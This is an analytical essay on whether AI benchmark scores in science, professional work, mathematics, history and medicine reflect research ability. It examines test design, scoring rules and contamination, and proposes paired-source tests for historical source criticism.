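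The errors also ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for questions about sequences of events. Because scores on some short puzzles predict scores on others so unevenly, we can't assume they predict performance in archival research. Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and that none resembles real work.

### Short problems and research problems in science

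Testing the same models on short problems and on longer research tasks gives more direct evidence. *FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports such a test, using two sets of problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The public version of the Olympiad set has 100 short-answer questions, which former medallists and national coaches wrote in the style of international student competitions. In one, the solver gets the results of an experiment with two drugs and must identify what mainly controls how cells splice a gene's RNA. The answer is the speed of the enzyme that copies the gene.

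The Research part has 60 public problems written by 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors. Each is meant to resemble part of a real project and take at least three to five hours. In one, the solver derives how certain waves travel through a magnetised plasma whose electrons have different temperatures in different directions. GPT-5 marks each answer against a ten-point rubric that gives credit for intermediate steps. An answer succeeds if it scores at least seven.

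GPT-5.2, the best model overall in the first FrontierScience results, had scored 92% on GPQA. It scored 77% on FrontierScience's Olympiad part and 25% on its Research part. At a lower reasoning setting, it scored 67.5% and 18%. These results may be a poor guide to current models, because they are about a year old and OpenAI did not include FrontierScience in the scores it published for GPT-6 Astra.

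The 52-point gap is better evidence than a comparison between an old quiz and a new test, because both parts were new and went through the same screening. The writers tested both on OpenAI's models and changed or discarded problems the models did well on. But the two parts are also marked differently. An answer that earns six rubric points fails, just like one that earns none. No human experts took the test, and Wang and colleagues say the problems are so specialised that a fair comparison might need people from each exact speciality.

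Some marks may also depend on recall. One chemistry problem asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its properties, and which synthetic method makes the change possible. The rubric gives a point for describing a particular process that the question doesn't name. A good chemist who didn't know that process might propose another sensible one and lose the point.

### Professional projects

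*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested models on whole pieces of professional work. More than 250 specialists contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. In one task, the model has to turn a circuit diagram into a finished circuit-board layout. The first version had 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The developers published 150 of the tasks and kept most of the rest private to limit contamination.

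The model works on a virtual computer, and a program usually compares its result with the specialist's. Many tasks have a basic requirement, such as a cutting tool not colliding with anything, and the model scores zero if its result doesn't meet it.

In the first results, from June 2026, the best system was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. It fully completed 24.0% of the tasks, compared with a score of 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shorter command-line tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, but the developers seem to have grouped the tasks partly by how badly models did on them, which makes this result less surprising.

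Scores have since risen quickly. On version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Part of the rise comes from the new version. GPT-6 Astra completed only 34.2% of the tasks on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived list of 147 tasks. OpenAI reports 59.3% for the same model, but that average includes partial credit.

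Sun and colleagues also examined why one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, failed. About three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which the researchers attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. This is surprising for a model that does so well on knowledge quizzes. The missing knowledge may be of a kind quizzes rarely test, such as which program an engineer would use for a job and how to use it. The system often wrote its own scripts instead of using the professional software.

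However, the benchmark tests little interpretation. Only two of the 122 tasks are legal, one of which is to calculate fees from a billing register, and only one is from the social sciences. The developers rejected any task whose only check was asking a model whether the result looked right. That makes the scores more trustworthy but excludes much of what historians and lawyers do.

### Open problems in mathematics

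Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can do research. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) observes that tests such as FrontierScience measure "demanding prerequisites for research", because someone already knows the expected result. Open problems have no known answer for a model to recall.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped to prove a bound of 186. The model also improved a term that had stood for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced problems with checkable answers.

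This is research by any reasonable standard, and it shows that models can do more than repeat what they have read. It is also a reason why inferring from a low score on a new benchmark that models can't do research is risky.

But in mathematics, unlike in most fields, a computer can check proofs written in a suitable formal language and verify the answers to many problems. Developers can therefore reward correct work automatically during training. Users can also run a model many times and keep only what passes the check, so a method that works once in a hundred attempts may be good enough. A hundred readings of Warren's letter would be much less useful, because a historian would have to assess each one, and some of the wrong ones would be persuasive.

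It is uncertain how far the skill carries over to fields without such a check. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, which developers probably did not train them on. Models also write software nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones. Both findings suggest that training on some tasks helps with others, but the puzzles and the software can both be checked. Epoch AI considers the evidence less clear for work that is harder to verify.

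Models show hints of progress in such work too. In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at the legal AI company Harvey says that GPT-6 Astra "distinguishes documents from established records" and points out unsupported assumptions, which is close to source criticism. A customer's praise in a product launch is weak evidence, but models may have the skill even though nobody has measured it well. Without an easy way to check a skill, it is harder to train and harder to notice when a model has acquired it.

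A program can check some parts of historical work, such as whether a quotation appears in a document or a date is right, so models may improve faster at these parts than at deciding how far to trust Warren.

### Missing skill or unfamiliar format

A low score on a new test may have little to do with the skill the test is supposed to measure. For example, every leading model scored below 1% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules players have to work out for themselves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves.

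The program used to run a model also affected scores on Agents' Last Exam. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, so someone who saw only the Codex score would have badly underestimated the model. But Sun and colleagues found that among well-designed programs, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of program.

The pass mark can matter just as much. Suppose a report is graded on 20 criteria of equal weight, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%. It passes almost every time if the pass mark is 70%, 39% of the time if the pass mark is 95%, and 12% of the time if it must meet all 20 criteria.

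Differences like this may help explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 does well on one professional benchmark and badly on another. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that it scores 75.5% on a set of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work, where an answer passes only if it earns 95% of the rubric, it succeeds in 10.8% of attempts. The tasks differ too, so the pass mark is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A strict mark may be right for tax, where one mistake can spoil a return, but test designers should justify it by what the work demands.

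New benchmarks also start with low scores partly because their designers want them to. A test that the best models already pass attracts little attention, and designers often remove questions that models get right. GPQA Diamond was also hard for models when it was new. Comparing a three-year-old quiz with a new research benchmark therefore exaggerates the gap between knowledge and research skill.

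If scores jump when researchers change the software or relax an arbitrary formatting rule, the test set-up was causing much of the failure. If a model makes the same mistake in every set-up, such as relying on a document without checking who wrote it, it probably lacks the skill. Experts should also attempt the tasks under the same conditions, because if they fail too, the test cannot show that the model is less capable than they are.

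## Setting research tasks in history

Since 2024, researchers have built several history benchmarks meant to go beyond school quizzes. An early one tests knowledge of obscure facts, and later ones include original sources or require written arguments. Models' scores range from under 3% to over 96%. Much of that variation comes from how obscure the facts are and how the answers are marked, so a low score is weak evidence that a model can't reason like a historian.

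### Facts about 600 past societies

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) presented HiST-LLM, a benchmark whose questions come from the Seshat Global History Databank. Seshat has recorded features of past societies since 2011. HiST-LLM uses about 36,000 of Seshat's data points, covering more than 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical data point records whether a society had writing in a certain period, with a scholarly reference and a short justification.

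Each data point becomes a question with the same four options. The model gets the name of a society, a period and a feature, and answers "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The two "inferred" answers are for cases where direct evidence is sparse but indirect evidence suggests the feature was present or absent.

HiST-LLM gives the model no evidence to assess, although the "inferred" options make it look like a test of evidentiary reasoning. The research assistants who coded the databank read the scholarship on a society before deciding whether direct evidence of writing survives. The model has to recall what scholars found, or guess by analogy with similar societies. Hauser and colleagues themselves write that the benchmark mainly assesses how well models retain facts.

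A model that always answered "present" would get 47% of the questions right, so Hauser and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the four kinds of answer and would give that model 25%. On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo did best of the seven models, with 46.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 33.6%. The choice of measure affects the ranking. Llama 3.1 70B is slightly ahead of GPT-4-Turbo on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, which seems to report the plain share of correct answers, but its balanced accuracy was five points lower.

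The models had trouble telling "present" from "absent", as well as direct from indirect evidence. When Hauser and colleagues scored only the choice between "present" and "absent", the best model reached 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 95.8% on MMLU's high-school world history questions, but roughly half that on Hauser and colleagues' test, which covers 600 societies. Both tests use four-option questions, and the second has no sources to analyse, so the lower score doesn't come from having to write or interpret sources. The obvious difference is that far fewer people have written about, say, administration in early Oceania than about the French Revolution. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but no historian took the test, and few could answer questions about so many societies from memory.

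### Manuscripts, maps and inscriptions

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces HistBench, which has far fewer questions but supplies material to work from. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote its 414 questions using sources in 29 languages. Of these questions, 96 are based on pictures and 88 on handwritten sources, while others use maps, inscriptions, sound recordings or video. Most questions (306) need an exact answer such as a name or date, and the other 108 are multiple choice.

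One question shows a deed from early eighteenth-century New England and asks how Johan Pattukqua was connected with the sachem, or Native American leader, who transferred the land. The options include witness, scribe and previous owner. Another question quotes a passage in Old Uighur, a medieval Turkic language, and asks who the "samtso ačari" was.

Historians spend much of their time finding and deciphering sources, which knowledge quizzes don't test. But once a model has read the deed, it only has to pick out Pattukqua's role. A historian would also want to know who drew up the deed and whether the sellers understood it as the buyers did, and such questions seldom have a one-word answer.

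HistBench has three levels of difficulty. Research assistants wrote most of the 166 questions on Level 1, graduate students and early-career researchers wrote most of the 172 on Level 2, and senior scholars wrote most of the 76 on Level 3. Qiu and colleagues set the levels by six criteria: how rare the source is, its language, its mix of formats, its legibility, the number of disciplines involved, and the complexity of the reasoning. Since only one of the six concerns reasoning, a question could be rated very difficult because its source is a damaged Syriac inscription, even if the inscription states the answer plainly.

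The models' scores did not follow that order of difficulty. All the models had web search. OpenAI's o3 scored 18.1% on Level 1, 41.3% on Level 2 and 43.4% on Level 3. The 25-point gap between Levels 1 and 3 is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 76 questions on Level 3. GPT-4o and Grok 3 also each scored about nine points higher on Level 3 than on Level 1.

How Qiu and colleagues chose the questions may explain part of this. They tried each question on several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and dropped it if more than two solved it without the source material. This probably removed many ordinary Level 1 questions and kept the peculiar ones. It also guaranteed that scores would start low. Another possible explanation is that rare languages are a bigger obstacle for people than for models. Few historians read Old Uighur, but a model's training data may include the text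 and a translation.

Better tools also raised scores. GPT-4o got 18.6% with ordinary web search and 27.5% with HistAgent, a program that let it transcribe handwriting, translate, and search scholarly books and articles. (The version of *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 28.5%.) The model was the same in both cases, so it made some errors because it failed to find or read a source, not because it misjudged one.

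### Written answers on the Chinese imperial examinations

Gao and colleagues released ProHist-Bench in April 2026 and published it at the ACL conference that July. The benchmark requires written answers and covers one subject in depth, the examinations used to select China's officials for more than 1,300 years. The researchers chose a single subject because historians usually specialize.

Six historians each drafted 100 questions, using 125 works that ranged from Qing-dynasty regulations to recent journal articles. At least one other historian reviewed each question, and two senior historians then checked them all. The historians tried using language models to draft the reference answers, but the models got terms and institutions wrong, so the historians wrote the answers themselves. The final set has 400 questions of four types.

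| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Term interpretation | 90 | Explain the term *gongshi*, a kind of examination graduate |
| Factual questions | 150 | Explain how entry inspections under the Qing dynasty prevented cheating |
| Historical reasoning | 120 | Discuss the Six-Grade System of promotion and demotion |
| Policy essay (*celun*) | 40 | Write an examination essay as a Qing candidate would have |

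Each question has its own rubric, with an average of 27 criteria, and a language model decides which of them an answer meets. Gao and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from late 2025. On the first three tasks, the top scores out of 100 were 29.3 for Gemini 3 Pro in the detailed results (26.7 in the summary table) and 28.1 for Qwen3-235B. Historians who took the test from memory did about as well, while those with reference works scored about 61.

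The models did much better on the policy essays, where Qwen3-Max scored 87. Candidates had to follow a fixed structure and avoid certain characters, such as those in emperors' names. Most models got the structure right nearly every time, although Qwen3-235B scored zero on one essay for breaking the rules. People can get dates wrong too. In the English version of a sample task, Gao and colleagues convert the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781, the kind of mistake their rubric penalises in models.

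On average, models scored 20.89 on questions labelled "general" and 8.39 on those labelled "hard", which were supposed to need several steps of reasoning, several sources or interpretive judgement. Gao and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that models lack "deep inferential capabilities", but the hard questions probably involve more obscure facts as well as more reasoning. About a quarter of the term definitions are labelled "hard", and defining an obscure term depends much more on knowledge than on inference.

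Models scored nearly as well on the reasoning task as on the factual one, which suggests that reasoning was not the main obstacle. The published scores of the 17 models that gave usable answers average 17.4 for terms, 19.2 for factual questions and 17.7 for reasoning.

Gao and colleagues also sorted the criteria into nine skills and calculated each model's hit rate for each skill, which is the share of that skill's criteria that the model's answers met. The table shows the highest hit rate any model achieved.

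| Skill | Criteria | Highest hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | 1,002 | 0.51 |
| Fact organisation | 6,452 | 0.26 |
| Historical comparison | 173 | 0.34 |
| Evidentiary reasoning | 732 | 0.38 |
| Comprehensive evaluation | 315 | 0.49 |
| Viewpoint integration | 97 | 0.23 |
| Academic expression | 1,167 | 0.45 |
| Classical writing | 91 | 1.00 |
| Temporal reframing (writing as someone of the period would) | 862 | 0.91 |

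No model met more than 38% of the criteria for evidentiary reasoning, 26% of those for organising facts, or 23% of those for viewpoint integration. Fifteen of the 18 models did better on evidentiary reasoning than on organising facts. These results contradict the idea that the models had the facts and lacked only the reasoning. They don't prove that the models reason better than they remember, because the criteria for evidentiary reasoning may be easier to meet.

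Models may also score low on viewpoint integration partly because they fail to recall particular theories. One question asks what scholars have proposed about the link between the examinations and the social changes between the Tang and Song dynasties. One criterion requires the answer to mention the historian Naitō Konan's early twentieth-century theory that the examinations changed fundamentally between the two dynasties. A model could meet this criterion by repeating the theory without assessing it, and would fail it if it didn't know the theory, however well it weighed the evidence. A criterion like this therefore doesn't test how well models resolve conflicting records, though Gao and colleagues conclude that they do this badly.

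ProHist-Bench also excludes questions that were too contested to mark by stable criteria. Like GPQA Diamond, it therefore leaves out many of the questions on which experts disagree.

Other results suggest that knowledge of the subject mattered a lot. Most models did reasonably well on the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties and worse on the Liao and Jin, which left fewer texts. Leading Chinese models beat those from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Chinese models.

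Some models also left out material they could have supplied. When Gao and colleagues told models to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 13.0 to 26.0. Kimi K2's rose from 22.8 to 36.1, higher than any model had scored with the standard prompt, though DeepSeek-R1's hardly changed. The prompt "discuss the Six-Grade System" doesn't indicate that the reasoning rubrics average 36 criteria. A fairer task would state how long the answer should be and what it should cover, without giving away the argument.

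### A school examination with sources

Models do far better on the *Matura*, Poland's secondary-school leaving exam. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history exams from 2023 to 2025. Every task except the essay comes with sources, such as texts, maps, photographs or tables. An experienced examiner checked the marks against the official scheme.

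Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while students averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model matched or beat about 94% of students. The essays hardly separated the models because nearly all got close to full marks. On the shorter questions, models scored zero in 8% of attempts (215 of 2,688).

Trzoss and colleagues looked at these failures and found that models sometimes reasoned from a source's contents without considering who wrote it and when. They call this "source decontextualization". For example, a model might date a chronicle to the tenth century because it describes tenth-century events, even though a monk wrote it 200 years later.

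One of the hardest questions for the models, from the 2025 paper, required them to read three extracts, "determine which of the documents cited in fragments A–C was created first", and justify the answer from the sources and their own knowledge. Four of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded once, and both Gemini models and Grok 4 succeeded every time. The models that failed could name the documents but put them in the wrong order.

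This question is at least about origin, but the failures have two possible explanations. A model may have judged a document's age by its subject, or it may have recognised the document but not known its date, which would be a failure of recall.

Trzoss and colleagues illustrate source decontextualization with a 2024 question that six models failed in every attempt. It asks which of two fragments of a chronicle describes later events. The researchers argue that the models compared the fragments' content and neglected the context in which the author wrote. But the question asks about the order of the events, not the order in which the fragments were written, and tells students to use information in both, so comparing the content is a sensible way to answer it. The models may have failed because they couldn't work out when the events happened.

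A third question, from 2023, is whether two sources came from the same propaganda campaign in communist Poland. It tests origin more directly, and the models averaged 46% on it. The results on the three questions suggest that some models have trouble placing documents in time, but they are weak evidence about why. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both chronology questions right in every attempt, so not all language models have this weakness.

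As with HistBench, models often did well on questions that people found hard. Most of the questions students found hardest combined a picture with a text, and models did especially well on that type. One was about the meaning of "Paris is worth a mass", a famous remark that is probably explained many times in a model's training data.

Contamination may also have helped the models, because the papers and their official answers are online. Models scored zero in 6.9% of attempts on the 2023 paper and 11.3% on the 2025 paper, although students found the two about equally difficult. This could be because the 2023 paper had more time to enter the training data, but three papers are too few to settle this.

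### Comparing benchmarks that differ in several ways

Some history benchmarks suggest that language models have expert ability, while others suggest that they fail. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five benchmarks and finds that models' performance collapses as tests move from contaminated to uncontaminated questions, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Hutchinson concludes that models excel at recognising patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

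The comparison alone can't support that conclusion, because any of these changes could lower the score on the second test. The table shows how much else varies among the history tests already described. It gives the leading model's score in each set of results, counting single attempts only.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must produce | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU world history | A question and four options | A choice of option | 95.8% |
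| HiST-LLM | A society, a period and a feature | One of four set answers | 46.0% |
| HistBench | A question, often with a document or picture, and web search | Usually a name, date or number | 32.4% |
| ProHist-Bench, first three tasks | A question | A written answer, marked on about 27 criteria | 29.3 |
| Polish *Matura* | Questions with sources | Short written answers and essays | 96.6% |

Results within a single test are more informative, since the format and marking stay the same. HiST-LLM uses the same kind of question for every region. GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.4% on Europe, higher than its 38.0% on Oceania but lower than its 46.7% on Central and South Asia and 49.2% on Latin America, which is not what we would expect if models simply knew Western history best. On the Polish examination, the two best models did almost equally well on Polish and world history, and the other six scored 2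 to 11 points lower on Polish history. Region evidently affects scores, but these differences are much too small to explain a collapse.

The question format could have a larger effect. If scores dropped between a multiple-choice history test and an open-ended one by something like the 31 points lost in Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical study, the drop would look like a failure of reasoning.

Even so, question format can't account for the whole pattern. The best models get over 96% on the *Matura*, which asks mainly for written answers, but the best score on HiST-LLM, which is multiple choice, was 46%. The amount written about the facts being tested explains this contrast better, because a school examination covers well-known events and a databank of 600 societies does not.

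Hutchinson may still be right that models reason badly about history, but the paper dates from November 2025 and several stronger models have come out since. To test whether reasoning is the problem, researchers need tasks that vary the required reasoning but keep the topic, wording and format fixed.

### One letter with different authors and dates

For source criticism, researchers can do this by changing who wrote a document, and when, without changing its text. None of the tests above includes such pairs, so the following example is invented. A mill burns down on 3 May 1645 while a company of soldiers is passing through the village. A letter about the fire survives:

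> The mill was already burning when the soldiers came over the bridge. I watched them from the far bank, and not one of them carried fire.

The model receives the letter and a catalogue note giving the letter's author, date and circumstances. It must then assess how strongly the letter supports the claim that the soldiers did not start the fire, and explain why.

In one version, the captain of the soldiers wrote the letter two days after the fire, to a colonel investigating it. In the other, the miller wrote it thirty years later. These letters deserve different amounts of trust, but a model that treated them differently might have based this on only the author or only the date. A full set therefore needs four versions, one for each combination of author and date. In all four, the catalogue note also states that the miller could claim compensation only if the soldiers were to blame, and that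 claims closed in 1650.

| Author | Two days after the fire | Thirty years after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The captain | Weak support. The captain was there but had a strong reason to deny it. | Weak support. The investigation is long over, but the captain still has a reputation to protect, and memories change. |
| The miller | Strong support. The miller was there and is giving up a claim to compensation. | Moderate support. The miller no longer loses anything by clearing the soldiers, and memories change. |

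A model that practises source criticism must change its conclusion when the writer of the 5 May letter is changed from the captain to the miller. If it concludes both times that the letter clears the soldiers, it is taking the text at face value. Answering both times that one letter can never be trusted is also a failure, because that suspicion ignores who wrote this one.

Some answers should stay the same. For example, the correct answer to whether the writer says the mill was burning before the soldiers arrived is yes in all four versions. Changing the letter's shelf number in the archive also shouldn't affect the model's assessment of the letter's reliability. These controls catch models that change their answers whenever anything in the note changes.

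The model should get credit only if it is right about both letters in a pair. Suppose it has to call the support "weak" or "strong", and one letter in each pair deserves each label. A model that ignores the author will give both letters the same label and be right about one. It would score 50% if each letter were marked separately, but zero if the pair were marked as a whole. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. A model with an 80% chance of judging each letter correctly, independently of the other, would get 64%.

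No model can have memorized who caused the fire, because it never happened. The topic, wording and format are identical across a pair, so they can't explain a change in the answer. Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so each version needs to be run several times.

A model could still pass by learning a crude rule, such as never trusting soldiers. To prevent this, another pair uses a letter that says the soldiers set the mill alight. The letter would be strong evidence if the captain wrote it during the investigation, because he would be making a damaging admission. It would be weaker if it came from a miller who was about to claim compensation. A model that always distrusted the captain would wrongly treat the miller's letter as the stronger evidence.

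Researchers should not tell the model to consider who wrote the letter, since Wineburg's historians checked without being told. They could then run the test again with a reminder. A model that passes only with the reminder can criticise a source but doesn't do so unprompted, and its users could fix much of that problem by adding a line of instructions.

The paired invented letters test whether a model uses information about a document's origin, but not whether it can find it. Real documents often come with no author named, or the wrong one, and historians have to work out the origin from handwriting, paper, vocabulary and the history of the collection. Swapping the author of a real letter wouldn't solve this, because a model that recognised Joseph Warren's letter to Franklin would be right to object to a note attributing it to a British officer. Before the test is used, historians should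 read all the versions to confirm that the text is plausible from each author and that they agree on how the conclusion should change.

With a second document, the same method can test interpretive synthesis. Suppose a neighbour wrote in a diary that evening about seeing a soldier with a torch near the mill, though it was dark and the neighbour was some way off. The model must write a paragraph on the most likely cause of the fire, using both documents. If the miller wrote the letter, the model should lean towards clearing the soldiers and explain why the neighbour may have been mistaken. If the captain wrote it, the model should give the diary more weight and leave the cause open.

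## Setting research tasks in medicine

A 55-year-old man in intensive care suddenly develops small blisters on his trunk and arms. He has had bowel surgery, followed by sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure, and he is wrapped tightly in blankets. The blisters stay intact when touched lightly but break under firmer pressure. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a harmless rash caused by blocked sweat ducts.

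*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate its method. The blankets are an important clue, and whoever wrote the case has already picked them out, as in a licensing question. At the bedside, a doctor would have to notice the blankets and think of pressing on a blister.

Doctors also have to change their minds as results come in. Medical researchers have to judge whether a study is sound and reconcile trials that disagree. Many tests now cover diagnosis, but far fewer cover how well a model appraises a study.

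### Revising a diagnosis

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how people revise a judgement. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and says how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. In an invented example, a 30-year-old woman has sudden chest pain when she breathes in, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The new fact is that she got off a long flight yesterday.

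The answer key comes from a panel of experienced doctors. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain that the score reflects how closely the test-taker's judgements match the panel's. In the usual method, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose ten experts judged the example like this:

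| The clot is now... | Experts who chose this | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely | 0 | 0 |
| No more or less likely | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely | 6 | 1 |
| Much more likely | 3 | 0.5 |

The ten experts would average only 0.77, so it makes no sense to compare a model's score with 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) describes a real test of this kind, on which specialists averaged 76.7 out of 100, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2, and medical students 51.6.

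McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so contamination is unlikely to have helped much. In their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models, with 63.6%. The final version, published in NEJM AI in 2025, covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians, who are fully qualified.

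McCoy and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length chose the extreme answers too often. Under this scoring, that habit lowers a model's score even when its reasoning is sound. In the example, a model that answers "much more likely" loses half the credit even though it moved in the right direction. Researchers could check how much this matters by scoring only the direction of each answer. But models also changed their estimates in response to findings that should have made no difference, which is a real failure of reasoning about evidence.

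The choice of answer key may matter as much as the model. On script concordance questions, which are graded against senior doctors' answers, o1-preview scored only 58%. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same skill by asking o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result, but its reference answers were probabilities that experts had derived from published studies. On those five cases, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 doctors and other practitioners varied far more than either model's. On a case about reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview was much closer to the reference than the practitioners were. So o1-preview may be worse than senior doctors at predicting what other senior doctors think, but better than many practitioners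 at working out what a test result means.

Five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. The script concordance scores are also for models from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

### Interviewing a simulated patient

CRAFT-MD, the test that Johri and colleagues built, requires the model to gather the facts of a case by questioning a patient, played by a second language model. The second model has the whole case but answers only in everyday language. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. In the blister case, the model under test asked the man's age, how long he had had the rash, and whether he had touched anything new or started any new medicines.

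Johri and colleagues ran 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in four versions of the test.

| What GPT-4 had to work from | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own interview with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's first statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| A one-paragraph summary of its interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |

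With answer options, GPT-4 scored about 19 points lower when it had to gather the facts by interview. Some of that drop could have come from having to piece together facts scattered over many replies, but condensing the interview into a neat paragraph restored only about four points, so most of the drop seems to come from facts that never came up. These omissions were partly due to GPT-4's instructions, which listed symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history as topics to ask about, but not a physical examination.

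*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop on neurosurgery board questions. Models newer than GPT-4 have the same problem. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into interviews. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then has up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient or request examinations and tests. A separate program returns only results that appear in the original report, including the actual scans and slides.

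All seven models scored 25 to 37 percentage points lower in the interviews than when they received the whole case. GPT-6 Luna scored highest with the whole case, at 83.9%, but fell to 47.4% in the interviews. GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 79.7% to 54.4%, which was the highest interview score. These figures count partly correct diagnoses as successes. A model that solves written cases better than another may therefore be worse at diagnosing patients it has to interview.

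To find out whether the models were asking the wrong questions or misreading the answers, Ravenda and colleagues gave all of them GLM's interviews and asked for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout, which had scored 23.6% with its own interviews, scored 48.0% with GLM's. GPT-6 Luna rose to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own score. The researchers conclude that the models' main weakness is how they gather evidence.

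This is a good experiment, but the transcripts included GLM's written interpretations of the scans and other images along with the evidence, so a model that couldn't read an X-ray got help with both questioning and reasoning. GLM's choice of tests also gave clues to its working diagnosis.

The gap between the two versions probably overstates the models' weakness too. The whole case includes the results of every test the patient's doctors eventually thought of, and some of those results nearly give away the diagnosis. Some of the reports date back to 1992, and a model that had seen one in training would recognise it more easily from the full text than from a one-sentence complaint. Ravenda and colleagues also tested mostly smaller or cheaper models, and no doctors. Doctors would surely lose accuracy as well if they started from one sentence, and the study doesn't show whether they would lose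 less than the models did.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

Models have usually done better than doctors when researchers have put both through the same consultations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which actors played patients in 159 scenarios and exchanged text messages with either a primary care physician or AMIE, a Google system that had to ask its own questions. AMIE's first diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the physicians.

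*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight such comparisons, six of which appear in the table. The model scored higher than unaided doctors in all eight.

| Task | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 302 difficult published cases, with ten guesses | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Text consultations with actors, first guess | 66% | 78% |
| Text consultations with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, three guesses | 68% | 80% |
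| Choosing an appropriate management plan at a first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients from hospital records | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients from triage notes | 55.3% | 67.1% |

The fifth row is the most relevant to gathering evidence. The system, MIRA, worked in a simulated hospital and chose its own questions and tests. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%. Models may be no worse than doctors at collecting facts, even if they are much worse at collecting facts than at interpreting them, as Ravenda and colleagues found.

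These set-ups favoured the models in some ways. Doctors rarely diagnose people by text chat, and they could not see or touch the actors. MIRA's cases involved only eight diseases, and a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries. But The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA and the latest version of AMIE run on outdated models, so current ones might beat doctors by more.

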